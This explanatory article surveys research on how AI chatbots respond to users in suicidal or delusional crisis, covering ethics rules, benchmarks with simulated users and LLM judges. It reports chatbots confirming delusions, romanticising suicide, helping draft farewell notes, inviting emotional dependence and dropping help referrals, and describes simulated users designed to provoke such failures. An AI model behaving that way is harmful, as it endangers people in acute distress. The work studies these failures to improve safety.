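# Studying how AI models treat users in crisis when distress cannot ethically be induced

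## The research problem and what ethics boards allow

Research on AI chatbots and mental health crises examines how systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini respond to people who are suicidal, delusional or otherwise in acute distress. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) cites a panel of more than 1,000 people aged 13 to 21, of whom 13.1 percent consulted generative AI for mental health advice. Among those aged 18 to 21, the share was 22.2 percent. In 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son to take his own life. The most direct way to investigate such claims would be to put people into a crisis and observe what happens, but researchers are not allowed to do this.

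A researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot's tenth reply to a suicidal user is safe cannot find out by sending it one alarming message, because the nine earlier replies shape both what the user writes and what the model answers. The direct experiment would be to make volunteers suicidal and record what happens when they use the chatbot, which no ethics board would approve. The researcher has to find a substitute: a script or a second language model that plays the user, a real conversation shared with the user's consent, a company's records, volunteers who are well, or patients who were at risk before the study began. Every substitute leaves something out, and how much that matters depends on what the researcher means by "safe".

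### Three questions about one reply

The response question is what a model says when a user shows signs of crisis. Answering it requires the model's output and a standard for judging it, but nobody in distress has to take part. In 2025 Jared Moore, a doctoral candidate in computer science at Stanford, and a team sent scripted messages to commercial chatbots. Mills Rodrigo reports that the chatbots responded appropriately to suicidal ideation 80 percent of the time. The systems included OpenAI's GPT-4o, so the figure describes a generation of models that newer ones have since replaced.

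A failure rate of one in five on a researcher's scripts does not show how often failures occur in real use, because the scripts do not show how often real people write such messages. Moore came to think that simulations were not enough and turned to real chat logs. Some of these came from the Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation that has collected almost 450 accounts of delusional spirals. Its founder, Etienne Brisson, told Mills Rodrigo that only about five percent of the conversations that ended in delusion or psychosis began with someone seeking therapy, but he conceded that people choose what to submit. This creates selection bias, which is error that arises when the people or conversations in a study differ systematically from those researchers want to know about. Conversations that went well seldom reach such an archive, so researchers cannot use it to calculate how often failures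 occur. Companies hold the full records, and some have published their own estimates of how many users show distress.

The effect question is how a model's reply affects the person who reads it. Answering it requires comparing what the person did after that reply with what they would have done after a different one, and no one can observe both. A log can show that a bad reply came before a suicide attempt, but not that the reply caused it, because the user might have made the attempt anyway.

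A reply can do well on one question and badly on another. If a chatbot gives a hotline number and ends the conversation, a rater working on the response question might score that as correct. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) warn in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, that cutting off a user in crisis may itself be harmful. Only evidence on the effect question could show whether it is.

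### The vocabulary of crisis

The word "crisis" covers several states that clinicians distinguish. Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life, from a passive wish to be dead to a plan with intent. Non-suicidal self-injury (NSSI) means deliberately hurting oneself without intending to die. It often occurs alongside suicidal thoughts, but Saltz and Leibowicz treat it as distinct. A delusion is a false belief that a person keeps despite contrary evidence, and psychosis is a wider loss of contact with reality.

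Risk also changes over time. Saltz and Leibowicz describe it as a spectrum along which people can move toward crisis and back, sometimes within a single conversation, so a label that fitted a user's first message may be wrong by the tenth. Even clinicians who can see a patient's history predict suicide poorly. The strongest predictors are past attempts and past self-injury, and most AI systems have no access to either.

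The primer quotes an estimate by Robert Litman, co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk will die by suicide over the next couple of years. Because these deaths are so rare, the effect question is hard to answer. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a trial would need roughly 2,100 high-risk people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 50 percent increase in deaths. Researchers therefore tend to measure suicidal thoughts, distress or attempts, and accept that these are stand-ins for deaths.

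### What the rules require

In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) must approve most federally supported research on people before it begins. Other countries call it a research ethics committee or board. A US board has at least five members, including someone whose main concerns are outside science and someone with no other tie to the institution. It follows the Common Rule, the federal regulation whose current text is in eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*.

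Much of the regulation depends on whether a study carries minimal risk, meaning that the harm or discomfort researchers anticipate is no more likely or severe than what people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. Boards use this standard mainly to decide how closely to review a study. The chair or an experienced member may review many minimal-risk studies alone, while riskier ones go to the full board, which can still approve them.

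To approve a study, the board must find that the researchers have minimized risks through sound design and expose nobody to risk unnecessarily. It must also find the remaining risk reasonable in relation to any benefit for the participants and the importance of the knowledge the study is expected to produce. If participants are likely to be vulnerable to coercion or undue influence, the study needs additional safeguards. The regulation's examples are children, prisoners and people with impaired decision-making capacity. It does not name suicidal adults, but the list is open, and a board may well ask whether someone in acute crisis has the capacity to consent.

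The Common Rule has no clause that forbids researchers to cause distress, but its general tests of risk and benefit rule out making someone suicidal. The participant could die and gains nothing from the study. The exposure is also unnecessary for studying how a model responds, since a researcher can send it a script. The same reasoning rules out assigning a suicidal volunteer to receive a reply that the researcher already believes is harmful. These limits help explain the appeal of simulation, since the regulation defines a human subject as a living individual, and a language model playing a suicidal teenager is not one.

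The limits are tighter for real teenagers. When a federally funded study offers a child no prospect of direct benefit, an IRB can approve at most a minor increase over minimal risk, and only if the study is likely to yield vitally important knowledge about the child's own disorder or condition. The Secretary of Health and Human Services must decide on anything beyond that, after consulting experts and taking public comment.

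Canada defines minimal risk slightly differently. Under the Government of Canada's *TCPS 2* (2022), the national policy on research with people, boards match their scrutiny to the level of risk. The policy's definition of minimal risk, which the University of Alberta's *Risk and Review Process* restates, compares a study's possible harms with those that participants themselves encounter in the parts of their everyday life that relate to the research. The US text does not specify whose daily life counts. A board would probably not accept the argument that, under the Canadian wording, another conversation about despair poses minimal risk to someone who already has such conversations with a chatbot every night. KPU's *Minimal Risk*, from Kwantlen Polytechnic University in British Columbia, lists research on sensitive topics that could distress participants as work that often falls outside the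 category. As in the United States, the category affects how closely a board reviews a study more than whether the board approves it.

### What boards do approve

Ethics rules can allow research that includes suicidal people or upsets participants, though people sometimes conclude otherwise. Matthew Nock, a Harvard psychologist who studies suicide and chaired the university's IRB for six years, discusses his experience in both roles in PRIM&R's *Ethical Challenges in Suicide Research with Matthew Nock, PhD*, a podcast from Public Responsibility in Medicine and Research. He estimates that about 90 percent of his group's work is now in clinical settings such as emergency departments and psychiatric units, where many patients are already at risk. Tonya Ferraro, who worked with him at Harvard, recalls that as chair he approached a difficult study by asking how the board could approve it. But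 Nock has heard from colleagues whose IRBs refused to allow suicide research, which he regards as unfortunate.

His own team shows participants suicide-related images, sometimes dozens of times, to measure reaction times that help predict suicide attempts. On average, the images do not significantly raise distress or suicidal thoughts, but some participants find them upsetting. The team explains this in the consent form and tells participants they can stop at any time.

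Boards also approve mild, short-lived stress in healthy volunteers. The eCFR gives solving puzzles under noisy conditions as an example of a harmless intervention, and psychologists have long run mood-induction experiments, which make volunteers sad for a few minutes. The rules therefore allow chatbot researchers to do more than people commonly think, but not to create a severe crisis.

### Does asking about suicide cause harm?

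The concern boards raise most often is that asking about suicide might prompt suicidal thoughts. For years, ethics committees wanted proof that a study would do no harm, but only such studies could provide it. Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues (2014), in *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?*, found 13 relevant papers from 2001 to 2013. None reported a statistically significant rise in suicidal ideation. In the largest randomised comparison they describe, 1,172 high-school students answered questions about suicide and 1,170 did not. Those who answered were less distressed two days later.

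The review's evidence is weaker than its headline suggests because several of the 13 papers tested help as well as questions, including telephone counselling for suicidal adolescents and a call to patients a month after an attempt. Any improvement in those participants may be due to the help. Trials that test the questions alone are therefore stronger evidence. One of these, *Impact of screening for risk of suicide*, enrolled depressed patients in London general practices. At follow-up, 28.0 percent of one group and 24.1 percent of the other had recently felt that life was not worth living, a difference well within chance. The trial had an 80 percent chance of detecting a 50 percent increase, as Shaughnessy points out in a commentary, so it could have missed a smaller one.

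Pooling studies helps with that problem, and three meta-analyses reached similar conclusions. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2017) combined 13 articles and found no significant iatrogenic harm (harm caused by the treatment or assessment itself). The Mental Elf's *Asking about suicide does not cause harm, in fact it may help* summarises a 2018 analysis by Blades and colleagues with 13,192 participants. Distress and suicidal ideation did not rise, and people who had been exposed to suicide-related content reported fewer later attempts. Cappelli, Polihronis and Cloutier, in *What's the harm in asking?*, reviewed 17 studies, pooled eight and found no significant effect, but they want more trials with a low risk of bias before they consider the question settled.

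Repeated questioning also seems to be tolerable. *Examination of Acceptability, Feasibility, and Iatrogenic Effects of Ecological Momentary Assessment (EMA)* covers studies in which people answer phone prompts over days or weeks. In one, researchers compared 14 days of prompts about suicide with 14 days of prompts about other bad experiences and found no difference in suicidal thoughts, attempts or self-harm. The evidence is thinner for children. The National Elf Service's *Asking preadolescents about suicide does not increase suicidal thoughts* describes a study by Hennefield and colleagues (2026), who questioned 192 children aged 8 to 12 every week or every month for a year. They found no significant increase in suicidal thoughts, although the estimate for the lower-risk group showed a slight increase (odds ratio 1.04 per survey, confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). The study had no comparison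 group of children who weren't asked about suicide.

Critics rightly object that averages can hide harm to individuals. One study reviewed by Dazzi and colleagues assessed 63 women with borderline personality disorder and past suicide attempts. Suicidality rose in 16.4 percent of the 764 assessment sessions and fell in 17.5 percent, which nearly cancels out, yet 44 of the women felt worse after at least one session. In *Effects of frequent assessments on the severity of suicidal thoughts*, too, a small number of participants gave negative feedback although the average showed no harm. *Suicidal ideation and research ethics committees*, a letter in reply to Dazzi and colleagues, takes the objection further and argues that no one can ever rule out that a particular participant will decide on suicide after a study. That is true, but it is equally true of a routine medical appointment, and rejecting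 studies for that reason would end the field. The risk is a sound reason to require safeguards, and boards have largely treated it that way.

These trials apply only partly to chatbots. They concern a question that a researcher chose in advance, usually with trained staff within reach. A chatbot may also agree with a user's hopelessness or elaborate a delusion over many turns, and none of these trials tested exposure to that. A researcher can cite them to justify asking participants about suicidal thoughts before and after a chat, but not as evidence that the chat itself is harmless.

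### What a board wants in a risk plan

*Suicidal Ideation and/or Behavior in Research Protocols* (December 2024) sets out what the ethics board at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF IRB) requires of studies that ask about suicide. Researchers should first consider whether they need to ask at all, since other depression measures may be enough. If they do need to, the board asks who on the team has the clinical expertise to review the answers, how soon that person will review them, whether the team can link an answer to an individual, and what steps it will take when someone discloses risk. A team must justify waiting longer than 24 hours to review identifiable answers. Researchers may not include the questions in screening forms that people fill in before consenting.

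Ethics boards treat anonymous studies differently because researchers cannot call a participant whose name they do not know. In these studies, researchers must explain why identifying participants is unnecessary or impracticable, tell participants plainly that no one will follow up on their answers, and provide crisis resources. Many online chatbot experiments would fall into this category.

Such plans rest more on judgement than on settled standards. When Nock began monitoring high-risk people by smartphone, he paused the work because the field had no agreed rule for when to intervene. On the PRIM&R podcast, he explains that his studies often set the threshold for intervening at 8 on a scale of 0 to 10. Some clinicians would act at 5, and others would not intervene at all because intervention changes the behaviour under study. During the pause, he convened a meeting that led to the *Consensus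 Statement on Ethical & Safety Practices for Conducting Digital Monitoring Studies* (Nock, Kleiman and colleagues, 2020). Nineteen of 21 experts opposed excluding people merely because their suicide risk was high, and nearly all agreed that a team should respond to a sign of imminent risk within 24 hours.

A 24-hour window suits a questionnaire but fits a live chatbot badly, because a dangerous reply reaches the participant within seconds, before anyone on the team has read it. A study that lets people at risk talk freely to a general-purpose model would need a check on each reply before it appears or a clinician watching live, and either one changes the product being tested.

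### Three ways a result can mislead

Even a study that satisfies a board may fail to answer its question. Researchers discuss such failures under the heading of validity.

A measure has construct validity if it captures what it is meant to capture. Nock and colleagues caution that a person who reports strong suicidal intent is not necessarily likely to act on it; they use self-report as a best estimate because nothing better exists. Chatbot studies face the same difficulty when they rate the chatbot's replies. If a rater gives full marks to any reply that contains a hotline number, the score may track the number's presence more closely than the reply's safety.

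Internal validity is the degree to which a study shows that the thing under study, rather than something else, caused a change. In the analysis by Blades and colleagues, suicidal ideation fell slightly in studies that measured the same people before and after exposure to suicide content, but The Mental Elf reports that exposure made no difference to ideation in studies that used a control group. People who join a study at a low point often feel better later whatever anyone does, so the studies with a control group are more trustworthy. Random assignment is the surest way to get a trustworthy comparison. Harris and Goh, in *Is suicide assessment harmful to participants?*, randomly assigned 259 people to either a suicide scale with intensive death-related questions or a quality-of-life scale.

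External validity is whether a result carries over to other people and settings, in this case to real chatbot users. The children in the Hennefield study had all taken part in earlier research on treating early depression, and 79.2 percent were White. Ethics committees had approved every study in the Blades analysis, and participants probably had safeguards that someone using a chatbot alone at night does not. Chatbots also keep changing, so a 2025 finding about GPT-4o can't be assumed to hold for a later model until someone tests that model too.

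## Tests with scripted messages and simulated users

Companies replace their chatbots so often that researchers need tests they can repeat on each new model. The cheapest tests involve no real user. A researcher writes what a person in crisis might type, sends it to the chatbot and scores the reply. These tests measure how a chatbot responds to apparent distress, and they differ mainly in how much the imagined user can react to the chatbot.

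### From one message to a conversation

In the simplest design, the chatbot gets a single message and clinicians rate its answer. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) used this design to assess how models reply to signs of suicide risk. Clinicians' ratings carry authority but take time, and the number of replies grows quickly. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) ran 25 models through 718 conversations three times each, producing almost 54,000 final replies to score. The team, from the data company Scale AI, therefore had clinicians decide in advance what a good reply should contain and used other language models to score the replies.

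Of the 718 conversations, 299 consist of one user message. The rest follow a fixed script, nearly always of three messages, and the chatbot answers each in turn. Every conversation has its own checklist of 6 to 20 yes-or-no criteria, each weighted from 1 to 20. The score is the weight of the criteria met as a percentage of the total weight. The median model scored 71.4 percent and the best 88.4 percent. The clinicians' reference replies scored 98.7 percent, but the comparison favors the clinicians because they were revising drafts that a model had written from the checklist.

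The median model scored 94.5 percent on avoiding harmful content but only 46.0 percent on de-escalation, meaning efforts to calm the crisis. Scores were lower on scripted conversations (68.5 percent) than on single messages (74.2 percent). Rein and colleagues do not explain the drop, because their clinicians could not reliably agree on which turn had gone wrong.

In a fixed script, the user's later messages are written before the chatbot replies, so they may not fit what it says. A branching script partly solves this by choosing each message based on the chatbot's previous reply. The most flexible method is to have a second language model play a user in crisis and respond to each reply, but the researcher then no longer controls the exact wording and has to show that the simulated user resembles a real person in crisis.

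### One pipeline, from persona to score

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues built a pipeline of this last kind, called SIM-VAIL, and described it in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (*Nature Medicine*, August 2026).

To create the personas, three psychiatrists first described five psychological vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and insecure attachment (a fear of abandonment and a constant need for reassurance). They combined each vulnerability with six user intents, producing 30 profiles. The simulated user might seek agreement with a distorted belief, permission for a risky act, reassurance that makes it easier to avoid something, or a close bond with the chatbot. It might also play down its symptoms or romanticise its suffering. Its instructions ruled out asking outright for step-by-step help with self-harm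 or violence, so the chatbot could not get a bad score simply by complying with such a request.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the user described in each profile. It was instructed to stay in character while steering the chatbot towards a safety failure, and to stop when it judged that one had occurred or after ten exchanges. Because a chatbot can answer the same message differently each time, the team ran every profile three times against each of nine chatbots. This produced 810 conversations with a median length of eight exchanges.

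Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each conversation as a whole and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated each exchange, from 1 to 10 on 13 dimensions of mental health risk. These include failing to respond to self-harm, endorsing distorted beliefs and inviting dependence on the chatbot. Weilnhammer and colleagues base most of their comparisons on one broad dimension, "concerning behavior", where 1 means none and 10 means clearly harmful.

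Twenty-seven clinicians gave 488 ratings of individual exchanges so the team could compare the judge's ratings with human ones. They also rated how plausible the exchanges looked and called only 1 percent clearly artificial.

### How far to trust an LLM judge

An LLM judge is an ordinary language model that uses a written rubric to score or label a conversation, often giving a short reason. In *DistressBench*, three models from different companies each answer yes or no to every criterion, and the majority answer counts. Researchers then compare the judge's ratings with human ratings on a sample.

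Raw agreement is a poor check when one answer is rare. In the *DistressBench* sample, only about 5 percent of the judgements on safety disclaimers were "yes", so a judge that always answered "no" would agree with the clinicians about 95 percent of the time without reading anything. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

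Kappa is 0 for a judge that always answers "no" and 1 for a perfect judge. Rein and colleagues' panel had an average kappa of 0.73 with individual clinicians, compared with 0.64 between pairs of clinicians.

In SIM-VAIL, the judge's scores correlated with a clinician's at 0.49, while the scores of two clinicians who rated the same exchange correlated at 0.41. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the judge is at least as reliable as an independent clinician. That is a fair reading, but a correlation of 0.41 means that clinicians often disagree about how worrying a single reply is, so matching them is an easy standard to meet. Agreement was better on whole conversations. One of the psychiatrists who designed the profiles independently scored a third of the conversations, and the scores were close to the judge's (an intraclass correlation of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement). But both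 were applying a framework that the psychiatrist had helped to write.

Judges are more reliable on concrete questions. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) scored simulated conversations on both safety and empathy. On safety measures, such as whether the chatbot directed the user to professional or social support, agreement between people and the judge ranged from 0.72 to 0.82, where 1 is perfect. On empathy it ranged from 0.31 to 0.55, and the human annotators agreed with each other only slightly more. Readers can therefore be more confident in a finding that a chatbot gave no referral than in a finding that it lacked warmth.

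A judge may also favour models from its own company. Weilnhammer and colleagues tested for this because Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best (lowest) score in an audit where it also played the user and scored individual exchanges, while another Anthropic model judged whole conversations. When OpenAI's GPT-5 took over both roles, Claude Sonnet 4.5's average rose from 1.02 to 1.9, still below the 3.02 of the runner-up, GPT-5. However, GPT-5's 3.02 came from the original audit with Anthropic models, so the comparison does not settle the question, although the team considers it settled. A fair comparison would put both chatbots through the audit that used GPT-5.

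### What SIM-VAIL found

Simulated users with psychosis or mania drew the most concerning replies, and those with OCD drew the fewest. Of the six user intents, romanticising an extreme state, seeking dependence on the chatbot and wanting help with something risky led to the worst replies. Results also depended on the combination of condition and intent. OCD profiles drew fairly safe replies unless the user sought dependence or planned a risky act. Profiles of psychologically healthy adults with the same six intents drew fewer concerning replies, so the intents alone do not explain the results.

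Weilnhammer and colleagues think the danger comes from behaviour that is usually considered supportive. Agreeing with someone's interpretation of events is often kind, but a person with psychosis may be reading hidden meaning into a coincidence. The researchers call this pattern a Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loop, in which each supportive reply strengthens the process that keeps the user unwell.

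xAI's Grok 4 had the highest scores of the nine chatbots. In the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google families the newer model generally did better than the older one, while the Grok models went the other way. The nine also included GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all of which now have successors.

Scores rose as conversations went on, most steeply for mania and psychosis. To test whether particular messages caused the rise, the team took the first reply in a conversation that scored 7 or more on the ten-point scale. They replaced the user message just before it with a calmer version and had the chatbot answer again. They also had it answer the original message again, to account for chance variation. The calmer message produced a much safer reply. In a second experiment, they replaced the chatbot's bad reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue. Later replies improved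 by about 0.4 points over the next five exchanges, a small gain that did not fade significantly during those exchanges.

None of these scores measures how often models fail in ordinary use. The model playing the user was trying to produce a failure, which explains some of the rise over a conversation. Weilnhammer and colleagues describe their results as a floor for mental health risk, arguing that 30 profiles cannot cover the variety of real patients. But few real users try to make a chatbot fail, so the risk in ordinary use could be either lower or higher than these results suggest.

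### What happens after the user says no

Many benchmarks, including the automated suicide-risk benchmark VERA-MH, reward a chatbot for recognising risk and pointing the user to help. But people in crisis often turn help down. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) wrote a branching script to test what chatbots do when this happens, and ran it on 17 chatbots in September 2026 (*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*).

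The simulated user starts with one of 15 statements that clinicians adapted from the Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a standard clinical instrument. Five express a passive wish to be dead, five express active thoughts of suicide, and five express some intent to act. When the chatbot recommends outside help, the user declines, for example by saying they would rather keep talking to the chatbot. If the next reply repeats the recommendation, the user declines again, up to ten times. Once a reply contains no referral, or after the tenth refusal, the user asks to change the subject and sends ten lines about medieval history. Each chatbot received every opening statement ten times, for 150 conversations per chatbot and 2,550 in all.

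The 17 chatbots behaved almost identically in their first replies, which included a referral in 99.7 percent of conversations. Nearly all of those referrals named a specific resource. A researcher who looked only at first replies would have concluded that the chatbots were about equally safe.

Nepal and colleagues counted how many times a user could refuse outside help before each chatbot stopped recommending it. The average ranged from 0.01 refusals for Claude Opus 5.5, which almost never repeated the advice, to 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which kept recommending help in nearly every case. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. In 53.6 percent of all conversations, the chatbot recommended help again after the user had changed the subject to medieval history.

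The count measures how persistently a model repeats a referral, not how safe the model is overall. The four Claude models rarely repeated a referral, but they asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply while the user was refusing help. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating the referral but asked about safety in only 0.7 percent of its replies after the change of subject. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated the referral through an average of 8.17 refusals and asked about safety in 90.7 percent of its replies after the change of subject. The counting rule is also strict. A chatbot that paused after the first refusal to ask what was putting the user off, before returning to the referral, would score 0.

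Gatekeeper training teaches laypeople to get someone in a suicidal crisis to accept help, and it relies on finding out what stands in the way. Of 8,818 replies that urged outside help during the refusals, only 2.0 percent asked about such barriers. Chatbots that stopped referring sooner tended to be more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support (a correlation of −0.80 across the 17), whereas gatekeepers learn to connect the person with others.

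The script also let the team vary severity while holding everything else constant. Chatbots sustained 1.26 more refusals after a statement of intent than after a passive wish to be dead, a modest difference compared with the gap of nearly ten between chatbots. Severity had a stronger effect after the change of subject, when the odds of a new referral were about ten times as high if the user had stated intent.

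In all five product lines where the team could compare consecutive versions, the newer version persisted less, and in the two OpenAI lines persistence fell by about half. Nepal and colleagues cannot tell why, and they do not claim that the older behaviour was better, since nobody has tested how much persistence helps. A scripted test cannot measure that. The test was also limited because its scripted user had no age or history and refused in the same words every time, whereas a real person might explain, soften or give in.

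### Why TIME reported a different result

On 9 October 2026, five days before the date on Nepal and colleagues' paper, TIME published an apparently opposite finding. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reported that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to resources. The finding and the date suggest that the research behind the article is *DistressBench*. Its best-known figure, 35.3 percent, differs from 99.7 percent mostly because the two teams counted different things.

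| | Nepal and colleagues | Rein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the models | Developer interface, no added instructions | Developer interface, with a standard instruction to be a helpful assistant |
| User's wording | Direct statements of suicidal thoughts or a wish to be dead | Clinicians' messages on 23 kinds of suicide and self-harm situation, some of them indirect |
| What counts | Any advice to contact, or be near, another person or service | Every resource action the clinician listed for that situation |
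| Reply scored | The first | The last |
| Result | 99.7 percent gave a referral | 35.3 percent of recognised crises missed at least one action |

Both teams used the developer interface, or API, which lets programmers use a model without the consumer app, so the contrast between the studies is not between an app and a bare model. The definition of a referral matters far more. A reply that gives a general hotline but omits a safety step the clinician wanted would pass in one study and fail in the other.

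Rein and colleagues' breakdown explains most of the gap. In conversations where the chatbot missed an action, it offered no route to human help in its final reply 18 percent of the time, and none at any point 5.5 percent of the time. These conversations made up 35.3 percent of recognised crises, so the two figures equal about 6 percent and 2 percent of recognised crises. On the broad definition, chatbots that recognised a crisis therefore offered some route to human help about 98 percent of the time.

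That calculation leaves out crises a model failed to recognise. Llama 4 Maverick, the weakest model in the study, met only 20.2 percent of the criteria for recognising distress. Models are more likely to miss a crisis when the user only hints at it. The company Mpathic tested chatbots on 300 role plays that 50 clinicians designed, each 10 to 15 turns long. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), the models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than less clear cases. Nepal and colleagues' opening statements need little interpretation, so 99.7 percent is best read as the referral rate for people who say plainly what they are thinking.

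### Changing one thing at a time

With real users, a researcher can rarely tell whether a chatbot behaved badly because of the model, the user's condition or the way the user phrased something. With simulated users, the researcher can copy a conversation and continue it in two versions that differ in only one respect.

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 chatbots with simulated users aged 13 to 17. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios and chose points where the teenager might react in different ways, which produced 983 variants. For instance, after a chatbot suggested telling a parent, the teenager agreed in one variant and declined in another. The team ran the variants with and without an added instruction that gave the user's age and told the model to focus on safety and reduce emotional dependence. An LLM judge scored the resulting 32,555 conversations on whichever of 22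 safety criteria applied.

Chatbots failed 43.3 percent of the criteria without the instruction and 24.9 percent with it. Failures involving emotional dependence, which the instruction mentioned, fell from 54 to 15 percent, but failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52 percent. Failures to respond to self-harm stayed close to 75 percent of the conversations where it came up. A developer who saw only the overall figure could easily think that a line about the user's age had dealt with the most dangerous cases.

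In the branched conversations, how often the chatbots failed depended on how the simulated teenager responded. When the teenager pushed back after a chatbot had set a limit, failures concerning diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points in the runs without the instruction. This happened with more than 80 percent of the chatbots. When the teenager declined outside help, failures involving emotional dependence rose for more than 90 percent of the chatbots, which fits the pattern Nepal and colleagues found in chatbots that stopped referring users to outside help. These comparisons cover only conversations in which the chatbot had first set a limit or offered help.

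Aquilina and colleagues isolated the effect of delusions. They gave 30 personas the same course of distress twice, once on its own and once tied to a delusion, such as a belief that the chatbot was sentient or that the user had a divine mission. Each conversation lasted 16 turns, and both versions opened with the same calm messages. Across 4,200 conversations with six models, the chatbots recognised distress about equally well in both versions, but they were up to 4.5 times less likely to direct the user to help when the delusion was present.

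The failure occurred mostly in openly downloadable models. Under the delusional framing, fewer than 5 percent of replies from GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the delusion to any degree, against 41 percent for Llama 3.3 70B and 53 to 61 percent for three smaller models. Without the delusion, every model stayed below 6 percent. Telling a model to assess the user's distress before answering improved safety when the delusion was absent but not when it was present, a limit that a test presenting only distress would have missed.

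### Comparing generations of models

Researchers can reuse simulated users unchanged, so they can also compare how models released years apart respond to the same distress. Transluce, a nonprofit in San Francisco that studies AI behaviour, did this on the largest scale so far. Its evaluation of 31 August 2026 covers more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 model variants, which eight developers released between May 2024 and July 2026. LLM judges scored 14 behaviours that Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Seven of the behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, and the other seven are exploratory.

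The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2 to 36 percent of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82 percent for older models, including GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce found almost no cases in which recent models endorsed or facilitated suicide. The remaining problems tended to arise when a model treated the user's situation as a task to complete. Recent models still helped with creative writing when the details suggested it was about the user's own suicide, and a few helped with farewell notes.

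According to Axios' *Study*, a news account of the evaluation, models increasingly combine helpful and harmful elements in the same reply. A model may urge the user to seek support and then supply the troubling text anyway. A judge that checked only for a referral would pass that reply.

Transluce's results and the finding that newer chatbots persist less after a refusal can both be true, because the two teams measured different things. A model can stop endorsing delusions and also stop repeating a hotline number. Whether newer models are safer depends on the behaviour, and the evidence for improvement is strongest where the older models did active harm. Transluce's percentages do not estimate how often failures happen in real use, because it designed many of its simulated users as difficult edge cases.

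Simulation exposes nobody to a harmful reply, and Nepal and colleagues needed no IRB review, but some tests still draw on real people's experiences. The clinicians behind *SAFE-Teen* could base scenarios on their own cases after removing identifying details, and Aquilina and colleagues based their personas on 40 reports of real delusions that chatbots had reinforced. OpenAI and Anthropic scanned users' chats and gave Transluce anonymised patterns, but not the conversations themselves.

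### Bare models and finished products

Most of these tests use the developer interface, whereas the public uses apps that may add hidden instructions, memory and safety filters. Transluce compared the two with special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It found that the apps were not generally safer, apart from showing banners with crisis resources. This supports using developer-interface tests as a guide to what the public sees, but the comparison does not cover the older models, which are no longer available in their makers' apps.

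It also does not extend to companion apps, which are designed to feel like a friend or partner. Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested these through their public interfaces in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*. The team, mostly from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, created six personas, from a teenage boy to an elderly person, each at two stages: suicidal ideation without a plan, and explicit planning. A language model played each persona for 20 turns against Replika, three Character.AI characters and four general chatbots. Ten runs of each combination gave 960 conversations.

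An LLM judge flagged an average of 15.1 harmful behaviours per conversation in the companion apps and 5.0 in the general chatbots. The general chatbots varied widely, with Grok 4.3 averaging 12.0, GPT-5.5 2.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 1.4. The companion apps did badly at both stages, and at the planning stage they also more often romanticised suicide or helped the user move closer to acting.

The gap between the best and worst products is too large to be an accident of scoring, but the exact counts are less certain. Six experts reviewed the rubric's definitions, but their review doesn't show whether the judge labeled the conversations correctly. One of the three Character.AI characters was a deliberately adversarial "Bully Cheerleader", and a different choice of characters could have changed the average for companion apps. Companion apps also change without public version numbers, so a team that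 repeats the test may not know whether it is testing the same chatbot.

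## How closely simulated users resemble people in crisis

Results from simulated users apply to real ones only if the simulated users write, reveal risk and react to replies roughly as people in crisis do, and if the chatbot under test behaves like the product people use. A mismatch matters only when it changes the chatbot's reply. For example, clumsy wording doesn't affect the result if the chatbot would answer a natural message in the same way. The audits described so far mostly checked whether clinicians thought the simulated users seemed real, which is easier to check than whether these conditions hold.

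### Clinicians' ratings

One of the most detailed checks concerns VERA-MH, the suicide-risk benchmark from the mental health company Spring Health. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 3 play users based on ten clinician-written profiles, in 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Three clinicians rated the user's realism in each conversation from 1 to 5. The team excluded the realism ratings of one clinician who had helped write the profiles.

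Raters gave the simulated users a median score of 4 for how they came across as people with mental health problems, but only 3 for how they communicated. In informal comments, raters named repetitiveness as the least realistic trait. After these ratings, the team gave its simulated users a memory of what they had already said, which seems to help.

Each profile also specified a level of suicide risk, and clinicians assigned the same level in 71.6 percent of their ratings. In 53 of the 59 mismatches, they rated the risk lower than the team had intended. The profiles called for low, moderate or high openness about suicidal thoughts, but clinicians' ratings matched the intended level only 36.5 percent of the time, compared with about 33 percent expected from random guessing. Some of this mismatch may come from the raters, because "moderate disclosure" is a loose category. Even so, if a benchmark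 cannot reliably simulate guarded users, it cannot show how chatbots treat them, and their risk is the hardest to detect.

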